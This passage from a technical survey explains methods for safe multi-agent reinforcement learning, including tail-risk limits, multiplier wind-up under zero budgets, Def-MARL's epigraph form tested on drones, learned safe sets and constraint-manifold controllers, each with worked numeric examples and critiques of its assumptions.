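Step 3 can still pick the wrong agent. Suppose one agent earns 100 with a risk contribution of 20, and another earns 10 with a contribution of 5. The algorithm picks the second because it earns less reward per unit of risk. But the first might be able to cut its risk by 5 and lose only 1 in reward, while the second would lose half of what it earns. Reward per unit of risk is an average, and the right choice depends on how much reward the next cut would lose.

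Gautier and colleagues tested RCA on simulated robots crossing rough ground to reach tasks. An ordinary move succeeded 40% of the time, and a careful move, which used one unit of the shared resource, succeeded 95% of the time. A planner that treated the team as one agent couldn't solve anything larger than two robots on a five-by-five grid within 5,000 seconds. On that grid, RCA earned about the same reward as the planner. RCA also met its tail limits in an advertising problem with 1,000 agents. No optimal solution was available for comparison in that problem, so the reward RCA gave up is unknown.

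The method assumes that agents affect one another only through the shared resource and that their costs are independent. It therefore doesn't cover shocks that hit many agents at once, which is when a tail limit matters most.

### Tail limits with more exploration

Tail limits are harder to learn than average limits because few episodes fall in the tail. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future costs. Its method, WCMASAC, also rewards agents for varying their actions, an approach known as maximum-entropy learning. This should help a team that would otherwise settle for a safe but poor policy.

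To divide the joint tail risk among agents, Liu and colleagues assume that the riskiest joint action consists of each agent's individually riskiest action. This is true at the two-robot crossing, where going is the riskier choice for both robots. It fails when two cars meet on a narrow road and are safe only if both keep left or both keep right. Neither side is riskier for one car alone, because all the danger comes from a mismatch.

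WCMASAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all six test tasks, in which several agents control one simulated robot under a speed limit. A version with the same learner but a limit on average cost also outperformed both methods on all six, which suggests that most of the gain came from the learner and its exploration. The tail limit lowered cost further on four of the six tasks.

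Liu and colleagues attribute MACPO's low reward partly to its conservative updates. But MACPO exceeded the cost limit on most of the tasks, so unused cost budget can't explain its low reward on those tasks.

They also varied how much of the tail the limit covered. A limit on the average of the worst 99% of outcomes is nearly the same as a limit on the overall average, while a limit on the average of the worst 1% concerns only rare events. Reward generally fell and safety improved as the limit focused on rarer outcomes. The training method stayed the same, so at least some of the lost reward was due to the stricter limit itself.

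### Why a budget of zero unsettles training

Robots that must never collide have a collision budget of zero. The multiplier λ then rises after every violation and can never fall, so its wind-up is permanent.

Suppose a pair of delivery robots can rush, drive carefully or stop, with task losses (the negative of their reward) of 2, 5 and 20 respectively. Rushing causes a violation of 1 and the other options cause none. The robots minimise the task loss plus λ times the violation, so careful driving is the best choice for any λ above 3. During exploration, however, random errors add an average violation of 0.05 to careful driving. Its total is then 5 + 0.05λ, so stopping looks better once λ passes 300. When exploration ends, careful driving causes no violations and is best again, but the robots may no longer be trying it.

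A large λ also makes training less stable. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) points out that the penalty's effect on the policy update grows in proportion to λ, so even a tiny violation eventually causes a huge change. Slater's condition, one of the assumptions behind the zero duality gap for single agents, also fails because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

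### The epigraph form

Zhang and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their method, Def-MARL, uses the epigraph form of the problem, which adds a variable z as an upper bound on the task loss. Let J(π) be the task loss of policy π and h(π) its largest violation at any step, which is negative if the team always has room to spare. The original problem is to minimise J(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0. The epigraph form splits it in two:

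- Inner problem: for a given z, find the policy that minimises max( h(π), J(π) − z ).
- Outer problem: find the smallest z for which that minimum is zero or less.

The inner problem has no constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning can work on it. For the delivery robots, suppose that careful driving leaves a clearance of 0.5 and stopping leaves 3. The last three columns show the inner objective:

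| Policy | Task loss J | Largest violation h | z = 3 | z = 5 | z = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive carefully | 5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stop | 20 | −3 | 17 | 15 | −3 |

When the bound z is 3, no policy gets to zero, so the bound is too tight, but careful driving gets there when z is 5. When z is 30, the robots have so much slack in their task that they stop, because stopping gives them the most clearance. Too large a bound therefore makes a team too cautious. Solving the outer problem prevents this by finding the smallest bound that works, which is 5.

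λ is a running total of past violations, but the agents solve for z again during operation, so early mistakes don't raise z permanently. Because z is subtracted from the task loss and doesn't multiply anything, a large z doesn't enlarge the policy updates.

Def-MARL trains the policies on randomly drawn values of z, so that they learn what to do for each value. After each step, it subtracts that step's task loss from z. If the bound z is 5 and the loss on the first step is 2, the bound on the remaining steps is 3.

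During operation, each agent uses its own safety critic to find z_i, the smallest bound at which it expects to stay safe. The team should then use the largest of these. If three agents need bounds of 4, 6 and 5, all three use 6. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as solving the outer problem centrally, as long as different values of z never lead to the same task loss. For this step, connected agents need to exchange only their values of z_i, although their observations already include information from neighbours.

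In the experiments, the agents skipped even that exchange, and each used its own z_i. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions on six tasks and found small differences in safety and task loss.

### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks, with three training runs per method and 32 starting positions. They compared it with fixed penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 and with several versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

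They also report that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier λ with a step size of only 10⁻⁷. If a team stayed 25 below its budget, λ would need 100,000 updates to fall by 0.25. In practice, λ stays close to its starting value, so the penalty is effectively fixed. This might explain why MAPPO-Lagrangian left its budget unused throughout Shmueli and Shperberg's HalfCheetah runs, if those runs used the same setting.

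Zhang and colleagues therefore tried starting multipliers of 1 and 5. With a multiplier of 5, or a fixed penalty of 0.5, the teams were about as safe as Def-MARL's but had a much higher task loss. With a multiplier of 1, or a fixed penalty of 0.02, the task loss was generally low but violations were frequent. In one task, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Def-MARL's agents covered all three, the weakly penalised teams left one agent behind, and the strongly penalised teams ignored the goals. A safe policy could cover every goal, so the strongly penalised teams were far more cautious than even a limit of zero violations required.

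Def-MARL didn't quite eliminate violations in simulation. On the six tasks with three-agent teams, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole episode. At the lower rate, up to 6.3% of episodes could have included a violation, because the unsafe agents could all have been in different episodes.

The safety critic's errors are one reason, and Def-MARL compensates for them by requiring some extra clearance. On a task where the agents form a line, Zhang and colleagues measured the price of this buffer:

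| Buffer | Agents safe throughout | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |

Going from 93.4% to 100% raised the task loss by about a quarter. Some of that caution was necessary only because the team's critic was imperfect.

They then flew small quadcopters. In one task, three drones went through a corridor to cover a set of goals. In the other, two drones kept a moving target in view without getting too close. The comparison was with model predictive control, which uses a model of the drones to plan a short way ahead and replans as they move. Each method had 16 starting positions:

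| Method | Corridor: success | Inspection: steps without a view | Inspection: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 85.5 | 100% |
| Central planner | 0% | 206 | 100% |
| Central planner, goals assigned | 87.5% | – | – |
| Separate planners | 62.5% | 251 | 43.75% |

The central planner often moved only the nearest drone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the planner getting stuck in a poor solution, though it looks like caution. Def-MARL's drones went through the corridor one by one. In the inspection task, they waited on opposite sides of the obstacles and took turns watching the target.

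Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine trials with seven drones. These are good results for hardware, but 16 successes in 16 trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 17%. The proofs assume that the algorithm finds the best policy exactly, and the method doesn't account for noise or communication delays.

### States from which a team can stay safe

An every-step limit can become impossible to meet before it is broken. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. The states from which some policy can stay safe forever form a controlled invariant set.

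In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024), the agents learn this set while they learn the task. Each agent has two policies. It uses its safety policy to keep the team as far from danger as possible, regardless of reward. It uses its task policy to earn reward, but only through actions after which the safety policies could still keep everyone safe. In states where the team hasn't learned how to stay safe, every agent follows its safety policy.

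The agents update their policies one at a time, so ten agents with five actions each have 50 options to check in each state instead of nearly 10 million joint actions. The known safe region never shrinks between rounds, so the agents gain freedom as training continues.

The drawback is that the safety policies reach only a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve safety by itself. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam that has started to slip, and they can save it only if both tighten their grip. If neither robot's safety policy does this, neither gains by tightening alone. The team then treats the state as lost and avoids it, so poor coordination makes the robots too cautious. Li and Azizan acknowledge that such states can exist and treat them as unsafe because the algorithm can't distinguish them from truly hopeless ones.

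Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, so the reward may be lower than the best possible. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, exact calculations and, for simplicity, finite sets of states and actions. Their practical algorithm, MADAC, replaces the exact calculations with neural networks and enforces the action restrictions with multipliers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. They report that MADAC earned much more reward than existing methods on standard benchmarks and reduced violations, but they don't claim that it eliminated them.

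### Building the limit into the controller

A designer who has a model of how the agents move can take safety out of the learning problem. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy gives each agent a nearby point to aim for, and a fixed controller computes how to move there safely. The learned policy needs no penalty for violations, so it has no multiplier that could grow too large.

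The controller adds a slack variable μ, which can't be negative, and requires

h(s) + μ = 0

As long as this equation holds, h can't be positive. The combinations of s and μ that satisfy it form a surface, called the constraint manifold. The controller removes any part of the intended movement that would take the agent off this surface, corrects for the system's natural drift and pulls the agent back if numerical errors have moved it off.

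The slack can change only at a rate that shrinks to zero as μ does. Suppose μ is the distance to a wall and can fall by at most μ metres per second. An agent 4 metres away may approach at up to 4 metres per second, and an agent 1 metre away at up to 1. An agent has to slow down as it gets closer, so it never reaches the wall.

Moving agents also need room to brake, so Guo and colleagues add a margin to the safe distance:

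d₀ + v² / (2a)

where d₀ is a fixed distance, v is the closing speed and a is the available braking. With v = 4 and braking of 2, the second term is 4 metres for an obstacle. For two agents that approach each other it is only 2 metres, because the formula assumes that both will brake. If one doesn't, the margin may be too small. If an agent could simply steer around the other, the margin may be larger than necessary, and no amount of training will reduce it.

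The guarantee requires known dynamics that change smoothly with the state and depend linearly on the control inputs. Each agent also considers only a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and obstacles. Guo and colleagues trained their policies with three agents and three obstacles and tested them with up to 21 of either. They report high success rates and almost perfect safety. If the proof is right, the remaining violations must come from situations that break its assumptions.
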